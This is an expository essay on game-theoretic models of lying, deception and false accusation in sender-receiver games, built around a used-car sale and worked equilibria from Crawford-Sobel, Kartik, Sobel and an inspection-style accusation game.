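# Lying and False Accusation in Sender-Receiver Games with Unequal Payoffs

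## The situation: a claim, a decision to believe it, and a possible accusation

A sender-receiver game is a model of communication from game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what other people decide. One player, the sender, knows a fact that the other player, the receiver, does not. The receiver has to act with little to go on except what the sender chooses to report. Economists use these games to study hiring, stock tips and sales talk, while philosophers and biologists use them to study how signals come to have meaning. In some versions, after the sender makes a claim, somebody may accuse the sender of lying.

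A used-car sale can involve a claim, a decision about whether to believe it, and an accusation of lying. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) asked people to imagine selling a car they had owned for a year. Twice in that year, the car would not start and needed a mechanic. A buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. Some participants had to choose between admitting the trouble and saying the car had never had any. In game theory, the seller is the sender, the car's condition is the state of the world, the reply is the message, and the buyer is the receiver. A payoff is whatever a player ends up with, in money or anything else the player cares about.

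The buyer can now dispute the reply before an arbitrator who can find out the truth. Whoever brings such a dispute is the accuser, who could be the receiver, as here, or a rival dealer or an inspector. Six quantities describe the incentives.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the car sale |
|---|---|---|
| p | probability that the state is good | share of such cars that are sound |
| G | sender's gain when the receiver accepts the favourable claim | the higher price of a trouble-free car |
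| L | a liar's loss on exposure | refund and fine |
| R | accuser's gain from a correct accusation | compensation |
| F | accuser's loss from a false accusation | a forfeited fee |
| c | cost of checking before deciding whether to accuse | a mechanic's bill |

### Talk, signals and evidence

The seller's reply is what economists call cheap talk. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, described such communication as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable.

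Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that talk can be worth listening to even though it doesn't affect payoffs directly, because people respond to it and their responses do affect payoffs. Their example is a firm, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If a low-ability Sally would get 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the easy one, she has no reason to exaggerate, and Rayco can simply ask her. If the demanding job is instead worth 2 to her whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and Rayco will learn nothing from the claim. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that between these extremes, talk can be vague but still informative.

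A one-year warranty costs the seller of a sound car little and the seller of a faulty car a lot, so a buyer can learn something about the car from the offer. Economists call this costly signalling, which differs from both cheap talk and verifiable information. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, separates cheap talk from verifiable information by whether the set of messages open to the sender depends on the state. Any seller can say "no problems", but only the owner of a trouble-free car can produce a genuine clean service record.

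*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) models such evidence by attaching to every false message a penalty so large that no sender would ever choose to send one. The sender can still withhold information. A right to accuse puts the seller's reply between cheap talk and evidence, because the seller loses L for a lie only if somebody disputes it. The seller therefore has to consider what the accuser stands to win or lose.

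### Equilibrium and belief

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. When Sally and Rayco both want her in the right job, it is an equilibrium for Sally to tell the truth and Rayco to believe her. There is also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which Rayco ignores everything Sally says, so she might as well talk nonsense, and her nonsense gives Rayco no reason to start listening. Farrell and Rabin point out that this equilibrium always exists in cheap talk. They find it absurd when interests agree, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want the listener to believe them.

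In games with private information, an equilibrium also has to specify beliefs, and those beliefs have to follow by Bayes' rule from what the senders do. Suppose half of all such cars are sound, every owner of a sound car says so, and one in three owners of a faulty car says the same. Out of 600 cars, buyers hear "sound" from 300 honest owners and 100 liars, so a buyer who hears it should put the probability that the car is sound at 300/400, or 3/4.

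The figures come from an abstract example of Wolitzky's that roughly fits the car sale. The seller gets 0 if the buyer walks away, 1 if the buyer takes the car as a repair job and 2 if the buyer takes it as a sound car. The buyer gets 0 by walking away, gains 1/3 by buying the car as what it is and loses 1 by buying it as what it is not. A seller who admits the fault sells a repair job and gets 1. When the seller says "sound", there is a 3/4 chance that the car is sound, so a buyer who pays for a sound car has an expected gain of 3/4 × 1/3 − 1/4 × 1 = 0, the same as from walking away. If buyers who hear "sound" pay for a sound car half the time and walk away the other half, a lie also earns the seller 1 on average. Neither side can then gain by changing its behaviour. This is a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent.

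In equilibrium, the buyer's payoffs determine how often sellers lie, and the seller's payoffs determine how often buyers believe them. If a successful lie became more lucrative, buyers would walk away more often, but sellers would not lie more. Wolitzky has a doubt about equilibria of this kind because they require owners of sound and faulty cars to lie at different rates, even though both care about the price and are equally indifferent between the two replies. A slight private preference for one outcome could override this pattern. A penalty for exposed lies eases that worry, because only the owner of a faulty car has to fear it.

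### Lying and deception

Sobel distinguishes lying from deception, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. He defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning is that the state belongs to some set, when the true state is not in that set. The definition does not depend on the speaker's motive or the audience's reaction. The true state here means what the speaker believes it to be, so an honest mistake is not a lie. A statement that includes the true state along with others is true, though it is not the whole truth.

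Telling a lie from an honest claim requires an accepted meaning for the words. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay on signalling, imagines a child learning words from a speaker who says "dog" and points to a dog four times in five and to a tree the fifth time. If the child considers only how often the word goes with each object, they cannot tell an occasional liar from an honest speaker whose "dog" means "probably a dog".

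Deception, for Sobel, is a matter of what the receiver ends up believing. A message m is deceptive if some other available message n would have left the receiver with beliefs nearer the truth. Formally, the belief after m has to be a diluted version of the belief after n:

belief after m = λ × (belief after n) + (1 − λ) × ρ

Here λ is less than 1, ρ is a belief that gives the true state zero probability, and the belief after n gives it positive probability. With only two states, this means that the receiver gives the true state less probability after m than they would have after n. The lying car seller meets this condition. The buyer puts probability 1/4 on a fault after hearing "sound", but would have put probability 1 on it after an admission. The buyer is right that 3/4 of the cars described as sound are sound, but the seller has still deceived this buyer about this car.

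Asking whether a message left the receiver worse informed than before can fail to identify deception, as the essay shows with fireflies. A patch of forest holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and otherwise nothing, and the predators copy the mating flash. Once the prey have adapted, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A flashing predator therefore raises the prey's estimate of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3, closer to the truth, while luring it in, so the flash does not count as deceptive under this test. Sobel's baseline partly shares the problem. If flashing and staying dark are the only signals, darkness now means "nothing here", and the predator has no more informative signal to send. Sobel's definition works better where the sender can always disclose unwelcome information, as in a car sale.

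Lies without deception are fairly common. If all sellers say their cars run perfectly, and buyers know this and ignore the claim, the sellers of bad cars lie without deceiving anyone. Sobel mentions inflated letters of recommendation as another example. Such lies are usually called puffery.

A true statement can deceive. Rogers and colleagues offered some of their imaginary sellers a different evasive answer to the buyer's question, that the car drives very smoothly and started last week without trouble at −5 °F. Every word is true, but the answer invites the buyer to conclude that the car has had no problems. They call this paltering. Rogers distinguished it from silence in an interview with Jena McGregor of the Washington Post, which the Los Angeles Times ran (2016). He said that a seller who merely leaves a buyer's mistaken assumption uncorrected lies by omission, whereas a palterer actively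 uses the truth to mislead. In Sobel's terms, neither seller has lied.

### Unequal stakes and unequal errors

Payoffs in the car sale can be unequal in two ways. The players' stakes can differ, as when a seller makes $500 by hiding a fault that costs the buyer $3,000 to repair. The accuser's losses can also depend on the type of error, since the accuser forgoes R by letting a lie pass but loses F by disputing an honest claim.

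If a correct accusation gains R = 100 and a false one loses F = 10, an accuser breaks even when one accusation in eleven is right, because one gain of 100 offsets ten losses of 10. If R = 10 and F = 100, ten in eleven have to be right. A buyer who thinks that one favourable claim in four is a lie should therefore dispute all of them in the first case and none in the second, even though the buyer's belief about the claims is the same in both.

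The amount of lying depends on this inequality between errors. In a mixed equilibrium, each side's payoffs determine how the other side behaves. Sellers can lie about as often as accusers will tolerate, which depends on R and F. G and L determine how much disputing it takes to make lying unattractive, and so how often accusers dispute.

Among the games Sobel discusses, the closest to the car sale is one by the economist Kristóf Madarász. The state is good or bad with equal probability. The sender earns a fixed sum from a favourable report and pays a larger penalty if an audit shows the report to be false. The receiver can buy an audit, at a cost that only the receiver knows, and then tries to choose the action that matches the state. In equilibrium, the sender reports honestly when the state is good and sometimes lies when it is bad. The receiver never audits bad news, and audits good news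 when the audit is cheap. The possibility of an audit therefore reduces lying but does not eliminate it. The game leaves out the risk of accusing an honest sender, because the audit always reveals the truth and a receiver who skips it cannot make an accusation.

### False accusations and baseless ones

An accusation is false if the sender told the truth. It is baseless if the accuser made it without checking and without evidence about the particular claim. A buyer who disputes every favourable reply on principle will make some accusations that are baseless but correct. A buyer who pays a mechanic and accuses an honest seller because the diagnosis was wrong has made a false accusation that had a basis.

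Baseless accusations can be profitable. If one in four favourable claims is a lie, R is 100 and F is 10, a buyer who disputes every favourable claim is wrong three times in four but still gains 17.5 per dispute on average. The buyer only needs to know how often sellers lie in general and never has to inspect the car. An arbitrator who discovers the truth about the car can penalise false accusations, but to penalise baseless ones the arbitrator must also know what the accuser did beforehand. A penalty on false accusations applies equally to a careful buyer misled by a bad mechanic and a buyer who never checked.

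If a buyer calls the seller's paltering remark about the cold start a lie, the accusation is false on Sobel's definition, even though the seller meant to mislead. Such accusations are probably common, since Rogers says in the Los Angeles Times article that people who discover a palter react as if the speaker had lied to them.

An accusation is also a message to other people. One reader, commenting on *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, describes it as a signal that they should fight back. The accuser may benefit from that response whatever the arbitrator decides, in which case compensation is only part of R.

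### What proofs and experiments can establish

A theorist can work out which behaviour is stable for every combination of payoffs at once. The result holds for players who pursue those payoffs and expect the others to do the same. Farrell and Rabin concede that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and also to question each other's statements less. In an accusation game these two departures have opposite effects, because less lying leaves fewer lies to catch, while less suspicion lets more of them go unchallenged. We can learn which effect is larger only by observing how people play.

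In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and knows the true state, so they can count every lie and every false accusation, which hardly anyone could do for real car sales. But the sums are usually small, and the players are often strangers with no reputation to lose. With language models, researchers can run the same game thousands of times and vary one payoff at a time. However, points in a prompt may not affect a model's choices the way money affects a person's, and a result for one model and one wording may not hold for others.

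## Theory: when lying pays if nobody can object

In Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, the sender and receiver want similar but not identical things, so their situation lies between the two versions of Sally's job application.

### How much a biased sender reveals

The state is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender learns t and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, uses the version that most applied work relies on, in which each player's loss is the square of the distance between the action and that player's ideal:

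receiver's payoff = −(a − t)²

sender's payoff = −(a − t − b)²

Suppose a department head knows that a project needs an amount of money t and asks a finance director to fund it. The director wants to grant exactly t, but the head wants t + b, where b is the head's bias.

If b = 0.1 and the director believed exact figures, a head whose project needed 0.5 would ask for 0.6. A director who expected this would subtract 0.1, but the head would then ask for 0.7. However much the director subtracted, the head would add 0.1 more, so the director could not rely on exact figures.

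A vaguer statement can be. Suppose the head says only "low", meaning below some cutoff x, or "high", meaning above it. The director grants the midpoint of the range, which is x/2 after "low" and (1 + x)/2 after "high". A head exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two grants, since otherwise heads on one side of it would switch messages. The head's ideal, x + b, therefore has to lie halfway between the grants:

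x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = 0.5 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the grants are 0.15 and 0.65. A head who needs 0.25 would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so this head willingly says "low". The only way to exaggerate is to say "high", which would bring a grant too far above 0.35.

With more than two messages, each range has to be 4b longer than the one below it. At b = 0.1, three ranges would need lengths of w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if w is zero, so at most two messages can work. At b = 0.05, three ranges fit, with cutoffs at 2/15 and 7/15. At b = 0.25, the lower of two ranges has zero length, so for any b of 0.25 or more the director learns nothing and grants 0.5 whatever the head says.

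Babbling is still an equilibrium at every level of bias, but at b = 0.1 both players do better in the two-message equilibrium. The director's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.031 and the head's from 0.093 to 0.041. Complete honesty would cut the head's loss further, to 0.01. Sobel points out that, before learning the state, a sender in this model would prefer the receiver to know everything. Being able to lie hurts the head, who cannot credibly give up that ability.

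### Why a rational receiver is not fooled on average

A director who hears "high" grants 0.65, the average need of the projects that heads describe that way. The errors cancel out over many requests, but a single grant can still be too large or too small. If a project needs 0.35, the head says "high" and gets 0.3 too much, whereas "low" would have brought a grant only 0.2 too small. "Low" would also have led to a more accurate grant for every other need between 0.3 and 0.4. Sobel calls a message damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better action. The director knows that this happens in one case out of ten, but can prevent it only by ignoring all requests, which would lead to larger errors on average.

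Whether the heads are lying depends on the words they use. A head who needs more than 0.3 and says "high" is telling the truth if "high" is understood to mean "above 0.3". If every such head instead claimed to need exactly 1, nearly all of them would be lying, but a director who understood this custom would still grant 0.65. Sobel shows that any outcome of the model can be produced by either vague but true statements or false ones. The number of lies is therefore a poor guide to how much information the receiver has lost.

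### What lets a lie succeed

Some receivers believe what they hear. In Wolitzky's car sale, a seller who lies breaks even when buyers accept half of all claims. Suppose 30% of buyers are credulous. The others then accept a claim only two times in seven, which brings the overall acceptance rate back to one half. Sellers lie no more often than before, and credulous buyers break even, because the suspicious buyers keep lying from becoming profitable.

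This protection fails once more than half of the buyers are credulous. If 60% are, a lie earns at least 1.2 on average, so every owner of a faulty car lies. Suspicious buyers stop buying cars that sellers describe as sound, and credulous buyers lose 1/3 per purchase on average.

Lying about one's intentions can also pay when some receivers are credulous. Sobel describes a model by Crawford in which one player announces a move before a game of pure conflict. Rational opponents ignore the announcement. Crawford adds fixed shares of senders who always tell the truth or always lie, and of receivers who always believe the announcement or always assume the opposite. A sophisticated sender who knows how common each type is can then gain by lying, while the receivers who respond mechanically lose.

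Deception can work on entirely rational receivers if they do not know what kind of sender they face. Suppose an investment is good half the time. Eight in ten advisers report honestly, and the other two always call it good. Out of 100 reports, clients hear "good" from 50 advisers who are right and 10 who are lying, so they should put the probability that the investment is good at 5/6. If every adviser were biased, a report of "good" would leave that probability at 1/2. Clients believe the biased advisers because most advisers are honest. In an extension of Crawford and Sobel's model, which Sobel cites, Morgan and Stocken found that the presence of unbiased senders gives biased ones more opportunity to deceive.

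A biased adviser can also save the lie for when it matters most. Suppose the same client asks for advice twice and finds out after each report whether it was true. A successful lie is worth 1 to the adviser the first time and 10 the second. A client who catches the adviser lying will not listen again, so the biased adviser tells the truth the first time, giving up 1 to keep the chance of gaining 10. Honest advisers also tell the truth, so the client learns nothing about the adviser's type from a true first report, and the second report still moves the client's belief from 1/2 to 5/6. If the first lie were worth more than the second, the biased adviser would lie the first time.

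The client in this example makes no mistake, but another example that Sobel recounts, from Ettinger and Jehiel, depends on one. Two people play the same game of pure conflict twice. Half of those in the first player's role are simple and always choose Up, while the other half calculate. The calculating players also open with Up, so the opening move gives no evidence of type. But the second player knows only that calculating players choose Up half the time overall, and does not distinguish between rounds. After seeing Up, the second player therefore raises the probability of a simple opponent from 1/2 to 2/3 and responds with Right, which loses 3 against Up and 7 against Down. The calculating player switches to Down and gains 7. At the correct probability of 1/2, Left would have been the better response, and Down would have earned nothing against it.

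### When lying has a price

In the models so far, sending a false message does not in itself reduce the sender's payoff. Kartik adds a direct penalty for lying, which may come from random audits, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying. Each message has a literal meaning, "the state is m", and sending it in state t reduces the sender's payoff by k(m − t)². The penalty grows with the size of the lie, and k sets its overall scale.

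One might expect senders to exaggerate less as a result, and for high k they do. But at any finite price they almost all exaggerate. A sender who can make the receiver think the state is slightly higher moves the action closer to the sender's ideal. The gain from this is proportional to b, and the cost of inflating the claim a little more is proportional to k(m − t). If the receiver can work out the state from the claim, these two forces must balance, which they do when claims rise with the state at the rate b / [k(m − t)]. Starting from an honest claim at t = 0, the solution is

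e^(−km/b) = 1 − (k/b)(m − t)

Take b = 0.25, where cheap talk conveys nothing, and set k = 1. Kartik's equations then give these results:

| True state | Sender's claim | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 |

The receiver discounts each of the first three claims by exactly the right amount. These senders give up part of their payoff to exaggerate and deceive nobody, but they would do worse if they told the truth. If the sender in state 0.3 claimed "0.3", the receiver would take it for the inflated claim of a sender in state 0.13 and act as if the state were 0.13.

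Senders claim a higher state than the true one, so their claims reach the top of the scale before the state does. Senders whose state is above about 0.66 all claim to be at 1, and the receiver, who cannot tell them apart, chooses the average of their states, 0.83. The equilibria Kartik studies generally follow this pattern when lying lowers the sender's payoff enough. Low types separate, meaning that each reveals its exact state, and high types pool on the highest claim. They pool because the state has an upper limit. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani showed that without such a limit every type can separate, however small the loss from lying.

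The penalty for lying cuts the receiver's average loss in the example above from 0.083 to about 0.003. It can also change who should make the decision. Without the penalty and with b = 0.1, the finance director does better to let the department head set the budget, because the director's loss is then b², or 0.01, compared with 0.031 from listening to requests. Kartik shows that at this level of bias, listening is better than handing over the decision once k is at least 1/4.

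As k approaches zero, claims become extremely inflated and the separating range disappears. As k grows without limit, claims approach the truth. If the sender can stay silent without penalty, Kartik's equilibrium still holds if the receiver treats silence as a sign of the lowest state.

Credulous receivers can have the same effect as a penalty for lying. If the receiver takes the claim literally with probability q, an extreme claim risks an action that is too high even for the sender. Kartik shows that this is equivalent to a penalty for lying with k = q/(1 − q), except that the penalty is smallest when the claim equals the sender's ideal action, t + b, rather than the truth. Senders who separate therefore claim more than t + b, and credulous receivers choose actions that exceed the truth by more than the sender's bias.

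In Kartik's model, the cost of lying depends only on the true state and the sender's claim. The model can represent an auditor who inspects a fixed share of reports, but not an opponent who decides whether to object after hearing the claim.

### The coin-toss game

Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, study a game in which the sender and receiver have no common interest. The sender sees the result of a coin toss and either reports it truthfully or lies. The receiver believes the report or assumes the opposite. The sender gains v if the receiver guesses wrong and loses w if the receiver guesses right. The receiver has its own prize for guessing right and penalty for guessing wrong.

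Let y be the probability that the receiver believes the report. A lie earns the sender yv − (1 − y)w on average, and the truth earns (1 − y)v − yw. The difference is

(v + w)(2y − 1)

This difference is zero only when y = 1/2. The same calculation for the receiver shows that the sender has to lie half the time, so the report contains no information about the coin. The stakes multiply the whole difference, so they don't affect where it is zero. A sender playing for 1,000 and a receiver playing for 1 would both still mix at one half.

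The stakes cancel out because the receiver loses the same amount by believing a lie as by rejecting the truth. Suppose instead that the receiver gains 1 for being right, loses 1 for believing a lie and loses 3 for rejecting a true report. The receiver is then indifferent between believing and rejecting a report only when two reports in three are lies.

Vieira and Fontanari then model players who imitate each other instead of calculating. Each role has its own population, and a player copies someone in the same role who has just done better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. In infinite populations, this produces endless cycles. When most receivers believe, lying spreads among the senders. Receivers then stop believing, which gives honest senders a higher payoff, so honesty spreads and belief returns.

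In finite populations, chance eventually breaks the cycle. One strategy dies out in one of the roles, and the other role adapts to what is left and wins from then on. If all senders have become truthful, for example, believers take over among the receivers. In 100,000 simulations of each setting, the role with more at stake, measured by the difference between winning and losing, was more likely to lose. Its members copy success faster, so they are usually the first to lose one of their two strategies. With equal stakes, each role won half the time. The larger the population, the more sharply the likely winner switched from one role to the other around that point.

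The starting mix of believers and disbelievers mattered in small populations. When only a tenth of receivers began as believers and the senders had far more at stake, belief usually won. The many disbelievers made truth-telling profitable, so the senders all quickly became truthful, and the few remaining believers then had the better strategy. This advantage faded as populations grew.

Vieira and Fontanari conclude that heavy reliance on high-stakes deception may backfire, and that subtle, low-risk manipulation may last longer. This conclusion goes well beyond their model, in which players can only copy strategies that somebody still uses. Once lying has died out, nobody can reinvent it. A real sender facing many trusting receivers would probably think of lying again, and the cycle would restart.

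### Lies by who gains and who loses

In the coin-toss game a successful lie always helps the sender and harms the receiver. Erat and Gneezy's version of the sender-receiver game allows for other cases. The sender rolls a six-sided die and reports the number, and the receiver guesses what it was. A correct guess leads to one pair of payments and a wrong guess to another. Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2019), in *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations*, set the payments for a correct guess to zero and work out the equilibria for each type of lie:

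| Type of lie | Effect on sender if believed | Effect on receiver if believed | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | gains | loses | mixed only |
| Altruistic white | loses | gains | mixed only |
| Pareto white | gains | gains | lie and believe; tell the truth and disbelieve; mixed |
| Spiteful | loses | loses | tell the truth and believe; lie and disbelieve; mixed |

The used-car lie is black. "Pareto" refers to the economist's term for a change that leaves nobody worse off.

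In the mixed equilibrium, senders tell the truth one time in six and receivers believe one time in six, for all four types. A receiver who believes the report is right one time in six. One who disbelieves it picks at random among the other five numbers and is right one time in five when the sender has lied, which is also one time in six overall. A lying rate of 5/6 here, like a rate of 1/2 with a coin, therefore means only that reports carry no information.

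The types of lie differ in whether the two players want the same thing. With spiteful lies both want a correct guess, and with Pareto white lies both want a wrong one, so they can settle on a pattern that suits them both. With black and altruistic white lies, one player wants a correct guess and the other a wrong one, so any predictable pattern gives one of them a reason to change. "Altruistic" refers to who benefits from the lie, not to the sender's motive. A selfish sender would never tell such a lie to a receiver who was certain to believe it, and does so in this game only because the receiver may choose to disbelieve.

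Capraro and colleagues also simulated populations in which people take both roles and tend to copy those who earn more. With spiteful lies, everyone ended up telling the truth and believing it, which pays both sides more than lying and disbelieving. With black lies, most senders lied and most receivers disbelieved, but the rates varied with the payoffs, a variation that the mixed equilibrium does not predict. When a successful lie was worth almost nothing to the sender, populations tended towards both lying and believing, possibly because disbelief died out before lying was common enough to make disbelief useful. With Pareto white lies, any rate of lying was possible, and lying became more common as the sender's gain rose.

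In these simulations, anyone could meet anyone. In *Lying on networks* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2020), players met only their neighbours in a network. Black lies spread less in small-world networks, where most contacts are local but a few links connect distant players. This held only when the sender gained less from the lie than the receiver lost, as when a used-car seller makes $500 by hiding a $3,000 repair. On a simple ring without the distant links, black lies were about as common as when anyone could meet anyone.

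## Theory: when accusing pays, and how that sets the amount of lying

Kartik's model has no opponent who decides whether to object. If the car sale includes one, the amount of lying depends on when a dispute is worth bringing.

### A small accusation game

A car is sound with probability p. Its owner, who knows its condition, either says it is sound or admits a fault. The owner of a sound car always says it is sound. The owner of a faulty car gets 0 for admitting the fault, G for a lie that nobody disputes, and −L for a lie that somebody disputes.

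The accuser hears the claim but cannot inspect the car. An arbitrator settles every dispute and always discovers the truth. For now, the accuser is a bystander, such as a rival dealer, who loses nothing when a lie succeeds.

| | Accuser disputes the claim | Accuser lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| Sound car, seller says "sound" | seller G, accuser −F | seller G, accuser 0 |
| Faulty car, seller says "sound" | seller −L, accuser R | seller G, accuser 0 |

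An honest seller keeps the sale after a dispute, though it may cost time and reputation.

Take p = 0.5, G = L = 1, R = 4 and F = 1. If the accuser never disputed a claim, every owner of a faulty car would lie. Half of all claims would then be false, and a dispute would earn 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 on average. If the accuser disputed every claim, nobody would lie, and each dispute would lose 1. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed.

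Let s be the share of favourable claims that are false. A blind dispute, meaning one without any check, earns sR − (1 − s)F on average. This is zero when

s = F/(R + F)

which is 1/5 here. To turn this into a lying rate, note that a share p of all sellers make an honest claim, while a share (1 − p) × (lying rate) make a false one. Accusers break even when the false claims times R equal the honest claims times F, so

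lying rate = (F/R) × p/(1 − p)

With these numbers, one owner of a faulty car in four lies.

The accusation rate follows from the liar's side. If accusers dispute a share a of favourable claims, a lie earns (1 − a)G − aL. This equals the 0 from an admission when

accusation rate = G/(G + L)

so accusers dispute half of all favourable claims. Four claims in five are honest, and the accuser cannot tell which, so 80% of accusations are false, and all of them are baseless.

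In this equilibrium, the average payoff from accusing is zero. If lying became more common, that payoff would become positive, accusers would accuse more often, and lying would no longer benefit the liar.

This game adapts the standard inspection game, a model of law enforcement described in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025). In the inspection game, a citizen gains g from a crime but pays a penalty if an inspector is looking. An inspection costs k, and catching a criminal brings a reward r. In equilibrium, the crime rate is k/r and the inspection rate is g divided by the penalty. The accusation game has the same structure, with k = F, r = R + F and a penalty of G + L, because an exposed liar forgoes G and loses L.

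One difference between the games is that every citizen in the inspection game could commit a crime, whereas the owner of a sound car has nothing to lie about. The ratio k/r is therefore the share of claims that are false, and the lying rate also depends on how many cars are sound.

### What each payoff changes

The table gives average results for 800 sales, 400 of sound cars and 400 of faulty ones. In each row, one payoff differs from the values above.

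| | Lies | Correct accusations | False accusations | Lies that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 100 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| L raised to 3 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| R raised to 8 | 50 | 25 | 200 | 25 |
| F raised to 2 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| F raised to 5 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

Raising the liar's penalty from 1 to 3 reduces the share of claims that accusers dispute from a half to a quarter and leaves the amount of lying unchanged. Accusations fall because a smaller risk of exposure is now enough to make sellers indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Honest sellers benefit because they face fewer disputes, but more lies succeed.

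Doubling the penalty F doubles lying but does not reduce the number of honest sellers accused. Accusers still dispute half of all claims, so that number stays at 200. The share of accusations that are false falls from 80% to 67%, but only because there are more liars to accuse. Judging the higher penalty by the accuracy of accusations would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that it had worked.

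Doubling the reward for accusers, R, halves lying, but 200 honest sellers still face accusations because the accusation rate depends only on G and L. If an honest seller lost more than G + L (2 here) in a dispute, the owner of a sound car would do better to call it faulty.

There is a limit to how far F can rise before accusations stop. Even if every owner of a faulty car lies, only a share 1 − p of claims are false. A blind dispute then pays only if (1 − p)R is greater than pF, so the silencing threshold is

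F = R(1 − p)/p

With p = 0.5 and R = 4, the threshold is 4. Above it, nobody accuses, so everyone with a faulty car lies and earns the full G. Raising L would not reduce lying, because liars pay L only if they are accused.

The threshold is much lower where most cars are sound. With p = 0.9 it falls to R/9, or about 0.44, so a penalty of 1 would deter every accusation. There may be more pressure to penalise false accusations in such a market, since a random accusation would be wrong nine times in ten, but a smaller penalty is also enough to protect liars there.

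### What it means to lie one time in four

Rasmusen (1992) points out in *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky* that a mixed equilibrium only requires a player's choices to look random to the other side. He cites an explanation by John Harsanyi in which small differences, hidden from opponents, make each player clearly prefer one action. The theory can therefore apply to real sellers even though they do not choose their answers at random. A lying rate of 0.25 could mean that one seller in four always lies and the others never do.

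Rasmusen's example is an American football captain who can pass the ball or run with it. Suppose the captain grows jealous of the attention his receivers get and comes to dislike passing. If the defence knows this, he still passes with probability 4/15, but the defence prepares for a pass less often.

A dislike of lying has the same effect on the accusation game. If every seller felt guilt worth 0.5 after lying, accusers would dispute only a quarter of claims, and the lying rate would stay at 0.25. If only half the sellers felt this guilt, and accusers could not tell which, those sellers would stop lying and the other half would lie twice as often.

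Conscience reduces the overall lying rate only when it is both strong and common. If nine owners in ten refused to lie even when nobody would object, lies would be too rare for blind disputes to be worthwhile. Accusations would stop, and the remaining owners would always lie, so the lying rate would be 0.1.

### Checking before accusing

Now suppose that the accuser can hire a mechanic for c = 0.4, and that the mechanic is always right. An accuser who checks a claim disputes it only if it is a lie. The accuser has three options:

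| Option | Average payoff per claim |
|---|---|
| Let it stand | 0 |
| Dispute it blind | sR − (1 − s)F |
| Check, then dispute only a lie | sR − c |

Checking breaks even when s = c/R, or one false claim in ten. Blind disputes break even when s = F/(R + F). As lying becomes more common, whichever of these points comes first determines where it stops. Checking comes first when

F > cR/(R − c)

which is about 0.44 here. Above this value, accusers check half of all favourable claims and let the others stand. The lying rate is

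lying rate = [c/(R − c)] × p/(1 − p)

or 0.11. False accusations vanish. A higher F changes nothing more, because accusers who check never have to pay it. It cannot silence them either.

If F is 0.2, guessing costs less than hiring the mechanic. The lying rate is then only 0.05, but about 95% of accusations are false. In 800 sales there are 20 lies. Accusers dispute 10 of them and also accuse 200 honest sellers. If F is 1 and the mechanic is available, there are 44 lies and 22 accusations, and every accusation is correct.

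The most useful change in F is therefore a small increase, from just below 0.44 to just above it, which reduces the share of honest sellers who are accused from half to zero and leaves the lying rate practically the same. Without the option of checking, a higher F only produced more lies.

Cheaper checks reduce lying further. If the mechanic charged 0.2, the lying rate would fall to about 0.05, the same as under blind accusation with F at 0.2. There would be no false accusations as long as F was above about 0.21.

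The cost of a check can also deter accusations. When everyone with a faulty car lies, a check is worth buying only if c is less than (1 − p)R. At p = 0.9 this limit is 0.4, which is what the mechanic charges. If sound cars are more common than that, a check isn't worth its cost, and a high F deters people from disputing without one. This assumes that the mechanic makes no mistakes, since an accuser with unreliable evidence would still risk incurring F.

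*How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) finds a similar trade-off for wrongful arrest. Stronger penalties for officers can reduce false positives but increase crime. If the penalties are very weak, however, officers investigate so badly that deterrence suffers, and making officers more accountable then reduces both crime and false convictions.

In the accusation game, lying is always lowest when F is lowest. This probably differs from policing because honesty is safer in the game. A seller who admits a fault has nothing more to fear from accusers, but police can arrest someone who has committed no crime, so careless arrests make obeying the law less worthwhile.

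### When the accuser is also the victim

A buyer has more reason than a bystander to dispute a lie. If the buyer would lose H by believing the lie, and a successful dispute prevents that loss, then disputing the lie leaves the buyer better off by R + H than staying silent. For a buyer, H therefore has to be added to R in the formulas above.

With H = 4, R + H is 8, so the lying rate under blind accusation falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and the silencing threshold rises from 4 to 8. Doubling a bystander's reward would have the same effect on lying, but here nobody has to pay a larger reward. Lies that go undisputed still hurt the buyer.

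When the mechanic is available for 0.4 and F is 1, the lying rate falls to about 0.05. Checking is worth more to a buyer than to a rival dealer because the buyer could lose 4 by accepting a lie, while the rival could only miss a reward.

### Tsebelis's result about penalties

In the basic game, raising L did not reduce lying. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result well known in the study of crime. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) compares the decision to go out without an umbrella with the decision to speed. Unlike the chance of rain, the chance of meeting the police depends on how people behave, because the police have less reason to patrol when fewer drivers speed.

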